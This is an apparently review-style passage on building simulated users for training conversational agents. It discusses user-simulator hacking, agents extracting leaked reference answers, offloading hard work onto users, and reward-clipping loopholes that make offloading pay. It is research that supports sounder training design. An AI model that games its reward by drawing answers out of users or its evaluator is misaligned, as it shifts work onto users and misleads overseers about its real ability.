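The paper's curves show that the agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner. Its performance stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the tests, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer, its retail score peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The score of the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent's.

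The first agent did worse with GPT-4.1 later in training than it had earlier, which is good evidence that it overfitted. It lost some general skill as it learned habits that worked with its training partner and failed elsewhere. A builder who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would not have seen this.

The researchers interpret the result as user-simulator hacking, but the paper shows no conversation in which the agent's phrasing drew out extra hints. The agent may instead have done all its own work, but become used to how DeepSeek-V3.2 words its requests and then misread GPT-4.1. Both explanations predict the same curves. The higher training reward is also ambiguous, because it is easier to learn to serve a customer who always gives the same reply.

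The agent seems unlikely to have extracted the full answer from the simulated user, which had no list of correct actions. *LOGIGEN* gives the simulator the customer's goals and constraints after removing tool names, database structure and internal identifiers. Only the program that computes the reward has the target database. The agent could still have drawn out a customer's preferences early, such as which flight she would accept if her first choice was full.

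To address this, the researchers trained their main agents with the more varied simulator, at a temperature of 1.0. The best of these scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, and the temperature experiment had shown no decline with that pairing. The score may well be sound, since training at 1.0 held up with GPT-4.1, but a test with a different simulator would be more convincing. The researchers suggest that future work use several models as simulators and add varied personas and interruptions.

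### Leaky simulators and the attempt to correct them

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. They write that simulators controlled only by a prompt often accept wrong outputs or reveal the correct answer too early, and that this "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Their evidence is a comparison of agents trained with different simulators. They do not report how often the simulators made these mistakes or show a conversation in which an agent learned to exploit one.

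In one study, Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on two tasks. In the first, it tutors a simulated student through a hard maths problem and earns a reward of 1 if a judge model marks its final answer correct. In the second, it edits a document with a simulated user, and its reward is the BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording of its final text matches a reference. In both tasks, the simulator has the reference answer in its prompt, so an agent could learn to extract it.

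Of the two faults, only leaking the answer would clearly help the agent earn these rewards, since the agent can repeat what the simulator leaked. If the simulator merely accepts a wrong answer, the agent still scores 0 in maths, because the judge compares its answer with the reference. Wang and colleagues describe agents tricking a simulator into giving "unearned success signals", but their own reward does not use the simulator's approval. In their setup, the main problem with a simulator that accepts everything is probably that the agent gets no useful correction.

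They also prove a limit on how far a poor simulator can distort an agent's average reward:

|average reward with real users − average reward with the simulator| ≤ R × Σ (H − i) × δᵢ, summed over i = 0 to H − 1

R is the largest reward possible at a single step, H is the number of turns, and δᵢ measures how much the simulator's replies at turn i differ from a real user's, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Early differences count for more because they affect every later turn. With seven turns and the same δ at each, the limit is 28 × δ × R. If δ is 0.01, the two averages can differ by up to 0.28 × R. If δ is 0.04, the limit is 1.12 × R, which is no help for a pass/fail reward because its averages can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

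The theorem is about an agent that has stopped learning, and δ depends on what that agent asks. A simulator might imitate people well when asked which date format the failing files use, but badly when asked for the corrected code. If training leads the agent to ask for the code more often, δ grows even though the simulator has not changed.

To make their simulator more realistic, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the user's side of recorded conversations, a step they call calibration. They say the aim is to match human behaviour, and parts of the paper refer to real human data. But according to the experimental details, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in all 1,860 maths conversations and 16,028 editing conversations, so the calibrated simulator learned to imitate another simulator.

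They tested each agent on 200 problems per task, and repeated the test three times:

| How the agent trained | Maths accuracy (%) | Editing score (BLEU) | Average output when editing (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2.47 |
| On fixed, recorded conversations | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3.09 |
| With the uncalibrated simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4.00 |
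| With the calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2.27 |

In maths, calibration added 2.2 points, or about four problems in 200, which is within the variation between runs. The agent also improved a good deal with the uncalibrated simulator, so any faults in that simulator did not prevent useful learning.

The editing result is more worrying. The agent that trained with the uncalibrated simulator scored 6.1 points lower than it had before training, even though training rewarded it for the same score used in the test. If its reward rose during training, the improvement disappeared when it was tested with a different simulator. We would expect this from an agent that had learned to get the reference text from its user. But the agent also began to write far more, and longer documents alone could lower the score. Conversations from training would help distinguish between these explanations.

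The agent trained with the calibrated simulator may also have scored well because the simulated user in the tests was familiar. Qwen3-235B supplied the recordings for calibration and also played the user in the tests, so only this agent had practised with an imitation of its test partner. *LOGIGEN*'s experiment suggests that it would do better even if neither simulator leaked anything. A test with people would have separated the effect of realism from that of familiarity, but Wang and colleagues tested only with the model.

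In one published test conversation, Qwen3-235B, playing the student, gave away part of an answer. The problem was to add up four values of a function, and the correct total was 10/9. The untrained tutor claimed that the function had no value at −3. The simulated student replied that (−3)⁻² = 1/9 was valid, which supplied the one term the tutor was missing. The tutor agreed but kept claiming the value was undefined, and never reached 10/9. A real student might have made the same objection, but an agent trained to use such replies could have added 1/9 to its other terms and earned the full reward.

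## Deciding what a simulated user may know and say

How much a simulated user can give away depends on the hidden information it gets and the rule for disclosing it. Builders choose both before training starts. The disclosure rule sets which questions release the information, how much the simulator reveals at once, and whether a prompt or a program enforces the limits.

### Three levels of knowledge

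The simulator for the broken date import could have one of three amounts of information. With preferences only, it has the private facts and wishes of a user who has never opened the code: the failing files put the day before the month, and the import should reject ambiguous dates. With the full specification, it also has a complete description of how the import should behave, including on the odd inputs that the hidden tests check. With the reference solution, it has the corrected code as well.

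| Question from the agent | Preferences only | Full specification | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which format do the failing files use?" | Day before month | Day before month | Day before month |
| "Which function is at fault?" | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, unless the specification names it | Can name it |
| "What should the corrected code be?" | Can only repeat the user's wishes | Could write code that fits the description | Can recite the fix |
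| "Anything else I should know?" | Could add that ambiguous dates should be rejected | Could list every required behaviour | Could volunteer the fix |

The simulated user answers the clarifying question the same way at every level. On these four questions, giving it the reference solution improves only the replies that do the agent's work for it.

The reason to give the simulator the full specification is that the agent may ask questions the table doesn't cover. If the agent asks what should happen to a row with no date, a simulator with only preferences must either say it doesn't know or make something up. The full specification lets it answer, but also creates a risk that it will write the code for the agent. A customer-support worker who knew exactly how the import should behave still couldn't write the function, but the simulator is a language model and could. Leaving out the reference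 solution therefore doesn't by itself stop the agent from getting code.

### Different rules for different tasks

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, set the level of knowledge separately for each kind of task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to draft a response, predict how the user would react, and revise the draft before showing it. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model played the user under these rules:

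| Task | Hidden information | What the simulator may say |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | The reference answer | Whether the agent is right, and which step is wrong; never the answer or a hint at it |
| Writing a Python function | The full specification of its behaviour | An answer to the question asked; never the whole specification, and no code |
| Writing a document | The author's notes and a target length | The smallest fact that answers the question; no pasted material or dictated text |

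In the coding task, the simulator's prompt forbids finished code, pseudocode and step-by-step algorithms, to keep the simulator from writing the function itself. In the writing task, the simulator has only the notes, and the scorer has the reference article. Even if that simulator ignored every instruction, it could reveal only the notes. Wang and colleagues' editing simulator, by contrast, had the reference text in its prompt.

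The coding prompt is less clear about broad questions. The simulator must answer every part of a question completely but not volunteer unrelated requirements. An agent could therefore list ten questions in one message and get ten answers. If the agent asks "Anything else I should know?", the simulator has to decide whether that counts as asking for all the requirements at once.

Zeng and colleagues report how much the simulator wrote, but not how often it broke its rules. In test conversations where the user replied at least once, the trained agent received an average of 2.57 replies per coding task, totalling 68.6 tokens. Coding replies therefore averaged about 27 tokens, and writing replies about 22. A pasted specification or a working function would usually be much longer, so the simulator can't have leaked either one often. Reply length doesn't help detect leaks in maths, where replies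 averaged 40 tokens but a final answer may need only one or two.

Their method can also leak information to the agent in a second way. After each conversation, the researchers ask the simulator how it would have replied to the drafts that the agent discarded, and they train the agent to predict those replies. The agent never sees these replies in conversation, but any information they reveal still affects its weights. Training repeated the same 480 coding tasks 16 times, so an agent could in principle memorise leaked details, although this wouldn't help it on new tasks.

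### Why designers still include the answer

The maths simulator has the reference answer so that it can check the agent's answer. Without it, the simulator would have to solve the problem itself, and might accept a wrong answer if it failed. A reference solution also covers details that nobody thought to write down. For example, the corrected import shows how to handle a row with no date, even if the specification never mentions one. Convenience is probably another reason, since datasets with automatic grading often already include reference answers, while someone has to write out what the user knows.

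In Zeng and colleagues' maths task, however, the simulator rarely needs the reference answer to judge correctness. The agent puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares each boxed answer with the reference and ends the conversation once one is correct. Any boxed answer that reaches the simulator is therefore known to be wrong. The reference answer still helps when the agent states the right result without boxing it, or asks the simulator to confirm an assumption. The simulator also needs some way to judge the discarded drafts, but the same program could check those. A final answer doesn't show which step of a solution is wrong, so the simulator has to rely on its own maths to find it.

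A builder could therefore give the answer only to the program, which would send the simulator just the result of its check. For the date import, the program would run the tests and report to the simulator that the March files still fail. A real user in customer support would know about as much, and the simulator would have no code to repeat to the agent.

### Feedback on drafts also discloses

An agent can get hidden information by showing a draft and reading the reaction, without asking a question. When Zeng and colleagues' coding agent shows a program, the simulator compares it with the specification and describes the most important mismatch, including the intended behaviour.

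The trained agent came to rely on this. At each turn it could ask a question, show a draft or submit. Questions made up 2.9% of its decisions in coding and none in maths, but 32.7% in writing. The researchers attribute this to the tasks, since a maths problem is fully stated and a coding request leaves only a few behaviours to infer, whereas a writing request leaves most of the document open. The disclosure rule may also have contributed. The simulator answers only the question it is asked, but when shown a draft it searches the specification for whatever the agent most needs to know, so the agent doesn't have to work out what to ask.

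Showing drafts to a user is a normal way to work and isn't necessarily offloading. But if a builder wants the agent to learn to ask before it writes, generous feedback on drafts makes that less likely.

Even a simulated user who says only whether an answer is right gives the agent useful information. The maths agent has up to four visible turns and earns the reward if any of them contains the right answer. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94). Real attempts at one problem tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true gain is smaller, but the score still measures solving with retries. Zeng and colleagues' trained agent scored 79.6% and used 1.78 turns on average, against 69.1% and 1.23 turns for the untrained model, and some of the improvement in score may come from extra tries. A builder who wants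 to measure unaided solving could count only the first answer.

### How much to release at a time

Zeng and colleagues' writing simulator may use at most two sentences and 400 characters per reply. The agent has six turns and so can receive at most five replies, or 2,000 characters in total if the simulator obeys. That protects a long article well, but the corrected date import might be ten lines of code and would fit easily. A limit on reply length only slows extraction unless the builder also limits the number of turns, and it may not even slow the extraction of short answers.

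The *InfoPO* paper includes a more generous prompt for ColBench, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python functions in conversation with a simulated user. The prompt has one slot for the problem description and another for hidden information. It allows one to four sentences per reply and doesn't forbid code. It also instructs the simulator to "provide additional relevant information" when the agent is making good progress.

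If the hidden information contained only requirements, the worst result would be an agent that asked too little. If it included the corrected import, the simulated user might give part of the fix as encouragement to an agent that found the right function. This would be premature disclosure, because the agent hadn't asked for it.

*InfoPO* trained its agent with the benchmark's own prompt and used this revised prompt only to test the finished agent. The revised prompt raised the average ColBench score from 0.480 to 0.483, so it seems to have revealed little extra information. But the agent had no chance to learn how to exploit it during training.

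The revised prompts for other environments let the simulated user reveal less. A simulated airline customer gives only the information the current step requires, and says so when it doesn't have a detail. In a guessing game, the simulator can answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". A user with a vague request answers specific questions about preferences, but does not list details the agent hasn't asked about.

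### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

A rule in the prompt works only when the simulator follows it, and training gives the agent many chances to find a wording that makes the simulator break it. Zeng and colleagues add some protection by having the simulator write its private reasoning, including which requirement answers the question, in a separate field from its reply. A program then sends the agent only the reply. The agent can still get the solution if the reply contains it.

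*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) removes the secrets from the simulator's prompt altogether. Its benchmark tests whether an assistant asks about lasting preferences that it will need in later sessions, when the user is offline. For example, a user never mentions disliking crowded or loud events, and the assistant later has to answer an invitation to one. The benchmark has 20 simulated people with 284 such preferences in total.

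When the agent sends a message, a language model called the Router checks whether the agent is asking about a lasting preference. If not, the simulator replies as usual, using its persona and the current task. If so, another model compares the question with the hidden preferences. If a preference matches, the system inserts a prewritten answer in the user's voice; otherwise it inserts a fixed phrase that deflects the question.

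This simulator can't recite a preference that isn't in its prompt, however the agent words its question. For the date import, the stored answers would cover the date format and how to treat ambiguous dates, so a request for the corrected code would match none of them.

The matching is now the weak point. If the Router misses a reasonable question, the simulator may improvise a reply that contradicts the hidden preference. A vague question gets a complete stored answer if the matching is too loose. Wu and colleagues checked both models by hand on separate samples, which is sensible for a test, but in training an agent could learn which wordings produce a match. The Router also reads a private note giving the agent's reason for the message, so an agent might learn to write notes that make vague questions look specific.

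In Wu and colleagues' tests of eight frontier models, giving a model the relevant preference raised its accuracy on later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points. Prompts that encouraged the models to ask questions recovered at most 15.5% of that gap. The paper concludes that the agents mostly failed to obtain the preferences. Strict matching could explain some of the failure, because a person asked broadly about evenings out might mention crowds, while the simulated user might deflect the question.

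### Storing the fact but not the conclusion

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that order deliveries, book travel and use local services for 56 simulated people. Some tasks leave out a fact the agent needs, and the designers write the user's clarification in advance. In one example, a user asks for a coffee to stay alert in a meeting on the 26th but doesn't say what time the meeting is. Earlier conversations show that she drinks high-caffeine coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. The prepared clarification is "The meeting is in the afternoon", and the grading criteria require a low-caffeine coffee delivered to her workplace.

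This divides the work well. The agent has to find the preference in the history, notice that the time is missing, and draw the conclusion. The clarification provides only the time. If she instead said "Get me a low-caffeine one", the agent could pass without looking at her history.

The same division would suit the date import. If the stored reply were "The failing files come from our German office," the agent would still have to work out the format and repair the code. But builders can take this too far. A user who knows the format would just say it, and an agent shouldn't have to infer it from hints.

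Chen and colleagues found that agents scored lower on personalisation tasks when information was missing. The average for Claude models fell from 46.0 to 27.4, and the average for DeepSeek models fell from 44.1 to 27.8. The researchers conclude that agents often act without noticing that they need to ask or look further. GPT-4.1 both played the user and graded the attempts, which is the same weakness as in Tajwar and colleagues' city game.

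A stored clarification covers only the gap its designer foresaw. If the agent asks whether colleagues want coffee too, the simulator needs another reply. Zeng and colleagues' writing simulator says it doesn't mind or leaves the choice to the agent, and their coding simulator says it has no further requirement. Both replies are safer than inventing a preference that the grading doesn't reflect.

### When strictness goes wrong

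Stored replies sound unnatural if every conversation uses the same words, and an agent trained on them may be unprepared for people who ramble or misunderstand. If the simulated user always deflects with the same words, the agent can also tell which topics have no stored answer, so it could try topics until one gets a different reply.

A strict simulator can also refuse questions that a person would answer. Deng and colleagues' strict customer says "No, that's all," which works only when the customer has already made every request. If the customer in Yao and colleagues' example had said this, the agent would never have heard about the other flight to cancel, and would have failed through no fault of its own.

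Builders can avoid this by having the simulated user mention everything it wants done, either at the start or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. The simulated user can still hold back details, such as the date format, until the agent asks about them.

The reply "No, that's all" is also untrue when details are still missing, and an agent that often gets it may learn that asking is pointless. The revised ColBench prompt tells the simulator to answer an overly vague question by asking for something more specific. This reveals no hidden information and encourages the agent to ask a better question.

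A simulated user should answer some broad questions in full. For example, "How should the import treat dates it can't read?" covers several requirements that only the user can settle. If the user followed the writing rule and gave only the smallest fact, the agent would have to ask repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues' coding rule fits this case better because it has the user answer completely whatever the agent directly asks.

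### Choosing the model that plays the user

Two models following the same disclosure rule can produce different conversations. *InfoPO* trained an agent with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, then changed either the simulator's prompt or its model in testing. UserGym, in the table below, is Qian and colleagues' set of eight environments.

| Simulated user in testing | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
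|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, official prompt | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini, revised prompt | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1, official prompt | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

On ColBench and τ²-Bench, the stronger model changed the agent's score more than the new prompt did. On τ²-Bench, this is probably partly because simulated users sometimes have to operate tools, and a stronger model makes fewer mistakes with them. The researchers suggest that stronger models also follow UserGym's limits on disclosure more closely, which can make its tasks harder. But the average UserGym score rose slightly with GPT-4.1, which gives little support for this suggestion.

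These scores don't measure disclosure directly. GPT-4.1 may have raised the ColBench score by answering more clearly or by revealing more information, and only reading the conversations could show which. Replacing the simulator's model partway through a project changes the training environment, even if every prompt stays the same.

### An order for the decisions

It makes sense to start with what the simulator has, because a rule about what it may say can fail. For the date import, the decisions could go in this order:

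1. **The agent's work.** The agent is supposed to find the faulty function and write the fix, so the corrected code stays out of the simulator's prompt. If the original bug report names the function, the builder removes the name.
2. **The user's knowledge.** If only a few facts matter, such as the date format, the builder can store an answer for each and let a program insert them. If the agent could reasonably ask about many behaviours, the simulator needs the specification and a ban on writing code.
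3. **Judging correctness.** A program runs the tests and gives the simulator only a symptom that a user would notice.
4. **What comes out unasked.** The user mentions every request, but keeps details back until the agent asks about them.
5. **Awkward questions.** "Which function is at fault?" gets "I don't know, I've never seen the code". A vague question gets a request to be more specific.
6. **Limits.** The builder sets the number of turns and decides how many drafts will get feedback.
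7. **The model.** Before training, the builder puts the four questions to each candidate model in many different wordings and reads the replies.

The first step isn't possible for some tasks. For example, a simulated student who has to recognise a subtle mistake may need the worked solution. The builder should then assume that some of the solution will leak, and plan to check the conversations during training.

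## Charging for the effort a question costs the user

If a simulated user can still give away part of the solution, a developer can penalize the agent for asking. A fixed penalty per question can stop useful questions before it stops the agent from extracting parts of the solution. Sun and colleagues instead base the penalty on how much work a question makes for the user. PPP (productive, proactive and personalized), their method for training agents in UserVille, combines this penalty with the usual reward for completing the task and a third term for how the user likes to be asked.

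### How UserVille grades a question

The vague requests in UserVille keep at most one key detail from the precise ones. One precise research question describes a teenager who disappeared several times over five years, then asks what colour shirt the police said the teenager was wearing in 2018. The vague version asks only about the shirt, so the agent has to ask which teenager the user means.

Each time the simulator replies to a question, it also uses the precise request to grade how much effort the question required. A question is low-effort if the answer was in the precise request, because the user already had that information in mind. It is medium-effort if the simulator could not or would not answer. It is high-effort if the simulator answered with information from outside the request, which represents a user having to read documentation or search the code.

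The agent loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, and gains 0.05 if all its questions were low-effort. The total is

reward = task score + effort term + preference term

The preference term adds another 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's wishes, and its penalties depend on the user. If the user wants no questions, the agent loses 1 for asking any. If the user wants at least three, the agent loses 1 for each question it falls short, so an agent that solves the task after one question loses 2, twice the reward for solving it. This pushes the agent to ask that user more questions whether or not it needs to.

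Suppose the precise request for the broken date import is a bug report that gives the date format but doesn't name the faulty function. The grades would probably be these:

| Message from the agent | Grade | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| "Which format do the failing files use?" | Low | None |
| "Which function is at fault?" | Medium if the simulator doesn't know; high if it works out the answer | 0.1 or 0.5 |
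| "What should the corrected code be?" | Medium if the simulator refuses; high if it writes the code | 0.1 or 0.5 |
| "Anything else I should know?" | Low if the reply comes from the report | None |
| "I could not find the cause. Please ask a developer to look." | No grade if this ends the attempt | None, but the task score is 0 |

The penalties mostly apply to the right questions, but they depend on what the bug report contains. If the report names the faulty function, "Which function is at fault?" becomes a low-effort question and can earn the bonus, even though the agent could have found the function by reading the code. In the run on the time-series library, the simulator graded the question low-effort although the reply included part of the diagnosis. A rule that rewarded only questions about facts the user alone has would treat such cases differently. The generic question also carries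 no penalty as long as the report has unrevealed details.

The medium grade also covers some questions that don't pass the hard part of the task to the user. One simulated user answers only multiple-choice questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the agent asks that user an open question about the date format, it loses 0.1, the same as if it had asked which function was faulty and got no answer. It also receives a preference penalty of 0.5.

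### Training with and without the charge

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model with 36 billion parameters, using GPT-5-Nano to simulate the user. The agent saw each task once as the precise request and 12 times as a vague request from users with different preferences.

The agent asked about 0.5 questions per attempt before training and about 1.2 after it. Low-effort questions increased steadily, medium-effort ones increased and then decreased, and high-effort ones stayed rare. When the researchers removed the effort term, the agent asked more questions, and the extra ones were medium- and high-effort.

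They also removed the other terms and compared the results on two tasks: finding the functions to change in a codebase and answering research questions. The proactivity score is the percentage of attempts that required no more than low effort from the user.

| Reward used in training | Coding: task score | Coding: proactivity | Research: task score | Research: proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
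| Task, effort and preference | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |
| Task and preference | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 26.60 | 47.42 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |

Without the effort term, proactivity on the coding task halved and the task score fell by 2.9 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent did worse because it asked high-effort questions instead of targeting what was blocking it. The run on task reward alone doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also had no effort term and its proactivity was almost as low, yet it got the highest coding score. The drop may instead come from the preference term, which sometimes requires extra questions and here had no effort term to balance it, or it may be ordinary variation between runs, since the published scores have no margins of error.

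The comparison gives little evidence that offloading work to the user improved task performance. The agent trained on task reward alone, with no penalty for user effort, scored only 0.5 points higher on coding than the agent trained with all three terms, and 1.2 points lower on research. The effort penalty therefore seems to have barely reduced task performance.

This result may not hold for simulators that have the answer. UserVille's simulator answers from the original request, so its replies to high-effort questions relied on what GPT-5-Nano could infer or remember, and may often have been wrong. If the simulator had the corrected code, a high-effort question could get the agent a working solution, and the agent trained on task reward alone might well perform best.

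An agent can also get a low proactivity score without asking any questions. If it gets a vague request, asks nothing and gives a wrong answer, the attempt counts as high-effort because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. The task-only agent's score of 42.45 could therefore include many such failures. The researchers published a breakdown of questions by grade for the agent trained without the effort term, but not for the task-only agent.

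### Fewer bad questions, and fewer good ones

In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues tested the penalties and bonuses separately:

| Setting | Questions | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalty only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The last column is the difference between the other two, calculated before rounding. The penalty removed about 96% of the bad questions, but also 70% of the good ones, even though it didn't apply to them. The agent can't be sure how the simulator will grade a question, so any question risks a penalty. Some of the lost questions may also have been unnecessary, since the answer to one can make another pointless. The bonus brought back some of the good questions without adding bad ones.

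The trained agent still asked questions when it had reason to. On vague coding requests, the share of attempts with at least one question rose from 50% to 100%, and the agent seldom asked any when requests were precise.

Its new habits also carried over to full repairs, in which it had to edit the code and pass the tests. On 100 of these tasks with vague requests, its success rate rose from 0.29 to about 0.36 during training, and its questions per task rose from 0.1 to 1.8. But with precise requests, its success rate fell from 0.558 to around 0.530. The agent seems to have got better at obtaining missing information but not at repairing code. That is reasonable for a method aimed at communication, but a builder who looked only at the results for vague requests could mistake it for an improvement in repair skill.

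The grades depend on the simulator, because the same model answers the questions and rates how much effort they took. When the researchers tested the finished agent with five models as the user, its coding score stayed between 54.66 and 58.06, but its proactivity score ranged from 74.85 with GPT-4o to 89.45 with GPT-5. Some of these models may have answered better or graded more leniently. Proactivity scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same simulator.

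### Penalties that disappear when the attempt fails

The training formula printed in Sun and colleagues' paper clips the total reward before the algorithm compares attempts, so any total below 0 becomes 0 and any total above 1 becomes 1. The figures below are calculated from that formula, not taken from the paper's results, and they leave out the preference term.

| Attempt | Total before clipping | Reward after clipping |
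|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with low-effort questions only | 1.05 | 1 |
| Succeeds with one high-effort question | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Succeeds with three high-effort questions | −0.50 | 0 |
| Fails with low-effort questions only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fails with one high-effort question | −0.50 | 0 |
| Fails with ten high-effort questions | −5.00 | 0 |

A failed attempt has no reward to lose, so penalties have no effect on it. An agent that fails after asking ten high-effort questions gets 0, the same as one that fails after asking one. The bonus, by contrast, raises the reward for a failed attempt but not for a complete success. If an attempt earns partial credit, penalties reduce the reward until it reaches 0. An agent that scores 0.4 loses all of it with its first high-effort question, and any further ones don't change its reward.

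Clipping can make offloading earn more reward than working alone when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the agent can repair the date import alone 17% of the time, and asking for the corrected code raises that only to 60% because the simulator's code is often wrong. The penalty for asking is 0.5. Without clipping, the average reward for asking is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which is less than the 0.17 for working alone. With clipping, the penalty reduces the reward only when the agent succeeds, so the average for asking is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which is more than 0.17.

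If the simulator's code always worked, asking would earn 0.50 with or without clipping, so a charge of 0.5 is too low for a task this hard. But the builder could raise the charge for high-effort questions to 0.9 without raising it for the question about the date format.

Clipping may be useful because, without it, one attempt with a dozen bad questions could get a reward low enough to inflate the group's standard deviation and hide the differences between the other attempts. A builder could get the same protection by limiting the effort charge to, say, 1 per attempt and letting the total go below 0. In UserVille, the charge evidently worked well enough to keep high-effort questions rare, probably because many attempts at the coding task earn partial credit, which the charge can reduce.

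### What programmers made of the trained agent

Sun and colleagues also had their 33 participants work with GPT-5, the original Seed-OSS model and the trained agent. Participants noted that the trained agent often asked clarifying questions and in many cases followed unusual restrictions, such as a requirement that questions be exactly two sentences long. They faulted GPT-5 and the original model for sometimes asking nothing and starting to code too early.

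The trained agent also asked real people more high-effort questions. These didn't necessarily make up a larger share of its questions, since an agent that asks more questions overall can ask more of every kind. Still, the low rate of high-effort questions in simulation did not guarantee a low rate with real people.

Participants complained about the loops of repeated questions already mentioned and about questions that were too general. Gaps in the reward could explain both complaints. The reward doesn't penalize a general question if the simulator can answer it from the bug report. An agent stuck in a loop loses 0.1 for each unanswered question, but if it then fails the task, clipping removes that penalty. Nobody has tested whether these gaps caused the behaviour, and the original model may have behaved the same way.

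Participants could take answers from the correct patch, while ordinary users might have to find a developer, so the study probably understates the burden on ordinary users. Participants could also have given the agent parts of the fix, so its success with them is weak evidence that it could do the work on its own. The patch seems to have influenced their judgements too, since one complaint about GPT-5 was that its changes went beyond those in the patch.

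### Limiting the number of questions

A simpler way to protect users is to limit how often the agent may interrupt them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of one to three questions with eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks. The simulated users gave details only when asked. Once an agent reached its limit, the system refused further questions and told the agent to proceed with the information it had. The study involved no training, so it doesn't show how models would learn to behave under a limit.

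The researchers also measure the cost of each question to the user:

attention cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

Both added terms run from 0 to 1, so the penalty for a question is between 1 and 3. A judge model scores avoidability before seeing the reply. The score is low if the answer is missing from the conversation, can't be found with tools, is needed for the task and is something the user can supply. The penalty for "Which format do the failing files use?" would be little more than 1. The penalty for "Which function is at fault?" would be about 2, since the agent could find the function with its tools. It would still be about 2 if the bug report named the function, which is the case UserVille's grades miss.

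This cost seems to reflect how tiring people find a conversation. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they judged one more tiring, it was the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their choices almost as well, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance.

The budgets had these effects on average, compared with unlimited questions:

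| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because agents can do many of the tasks without asking anything. The average reward was 49.4 out of 100 with unlimited questions and about 35.4 with none, so asking added 14 points. With one question allowed, agents earned about 42.3. They kept 86% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but only half of the 14 points added by asking. The last column is therefore the better guide to whether a budget harms useful clarification.

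Zhang and colleagues also had the agent review each question before sending it. The review could block a question that the user had already answered or that a tool could answer, which directly defends against work transfer. When given a record of the user's earlier answers, the review lowered attention cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward. It blocked 20% of the least valuable questions and 5% of the most valuable.

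On the shopping tasks, though, the review often treated what the shop offered as what the customer wanted. If a product page listed several waist sizes, it could count the size as known and block a question about it. About 95% of the questions it blocked there concerned requirements that only the customer could supply. The researchers then required it to give a specific reason for each block, and in a follow-up with three models, reward on these tasks rose by 5.2 points. Anyone who trains an agent with such a filter should check which questions it rejects, because blocking necessary questions could teach the agent to guess.

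### A robot with a question allowance

Researchers have also used budgets in training. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated household robots on requests such as "Bring the cup", in homes with several cups. The robot could ask only yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size. In unfamiliar homes, it succeeded 89.8% of the time with questions and 33.7% without them, which was no better than picking a candidate at random.

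The researchers calculated the minimum number of questions needed to settle each request. They then trained separate robots that could ask that minimum, or one, two or four questions more, without penalty. Robots with larger allowances succeeded more often, but also asked more questions than they needed. Even the robot allowed only the minimum asked about 2.6 times that many in unfamiliar homes.

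The penalty was probably too small to prevent this. The robot earned 10 for completing the task and lost 0.05 for each question over its allowance, so 200 extra questions would cancel one success. It also earned up to 1 in total for useful questions. The "budget" was a small penalty that applied only once the allowance was used up, whereas Zhang and colleagues enforced a hard limit.

Some robots may have used the extra questions to avoid reasoning. On new kinds of request, success fell as the number of questions rose to about ten, then increased again between ten and fifteen. Ramrakhya and colleagues take this to mean that a robot can resolve the ambiguity by asking far more questions than it needs. A robot that names one cup after another until the user says yes doesn't have to work out which feature distinguishes the cups. The yes-or-no format prevents the robot from getting the answer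 in one reply, but it can still have the user do the search in small steps.

### What a budget stops and what fits inside it

A hard limit on the number of questions stops offloading that takes many messages. A coding agent limited to three questions can't ask the user to check a dozen functions one at a time or get into the loops that the programmers complained about. The robot couldn't ask about every cup in a crowded kitchen.

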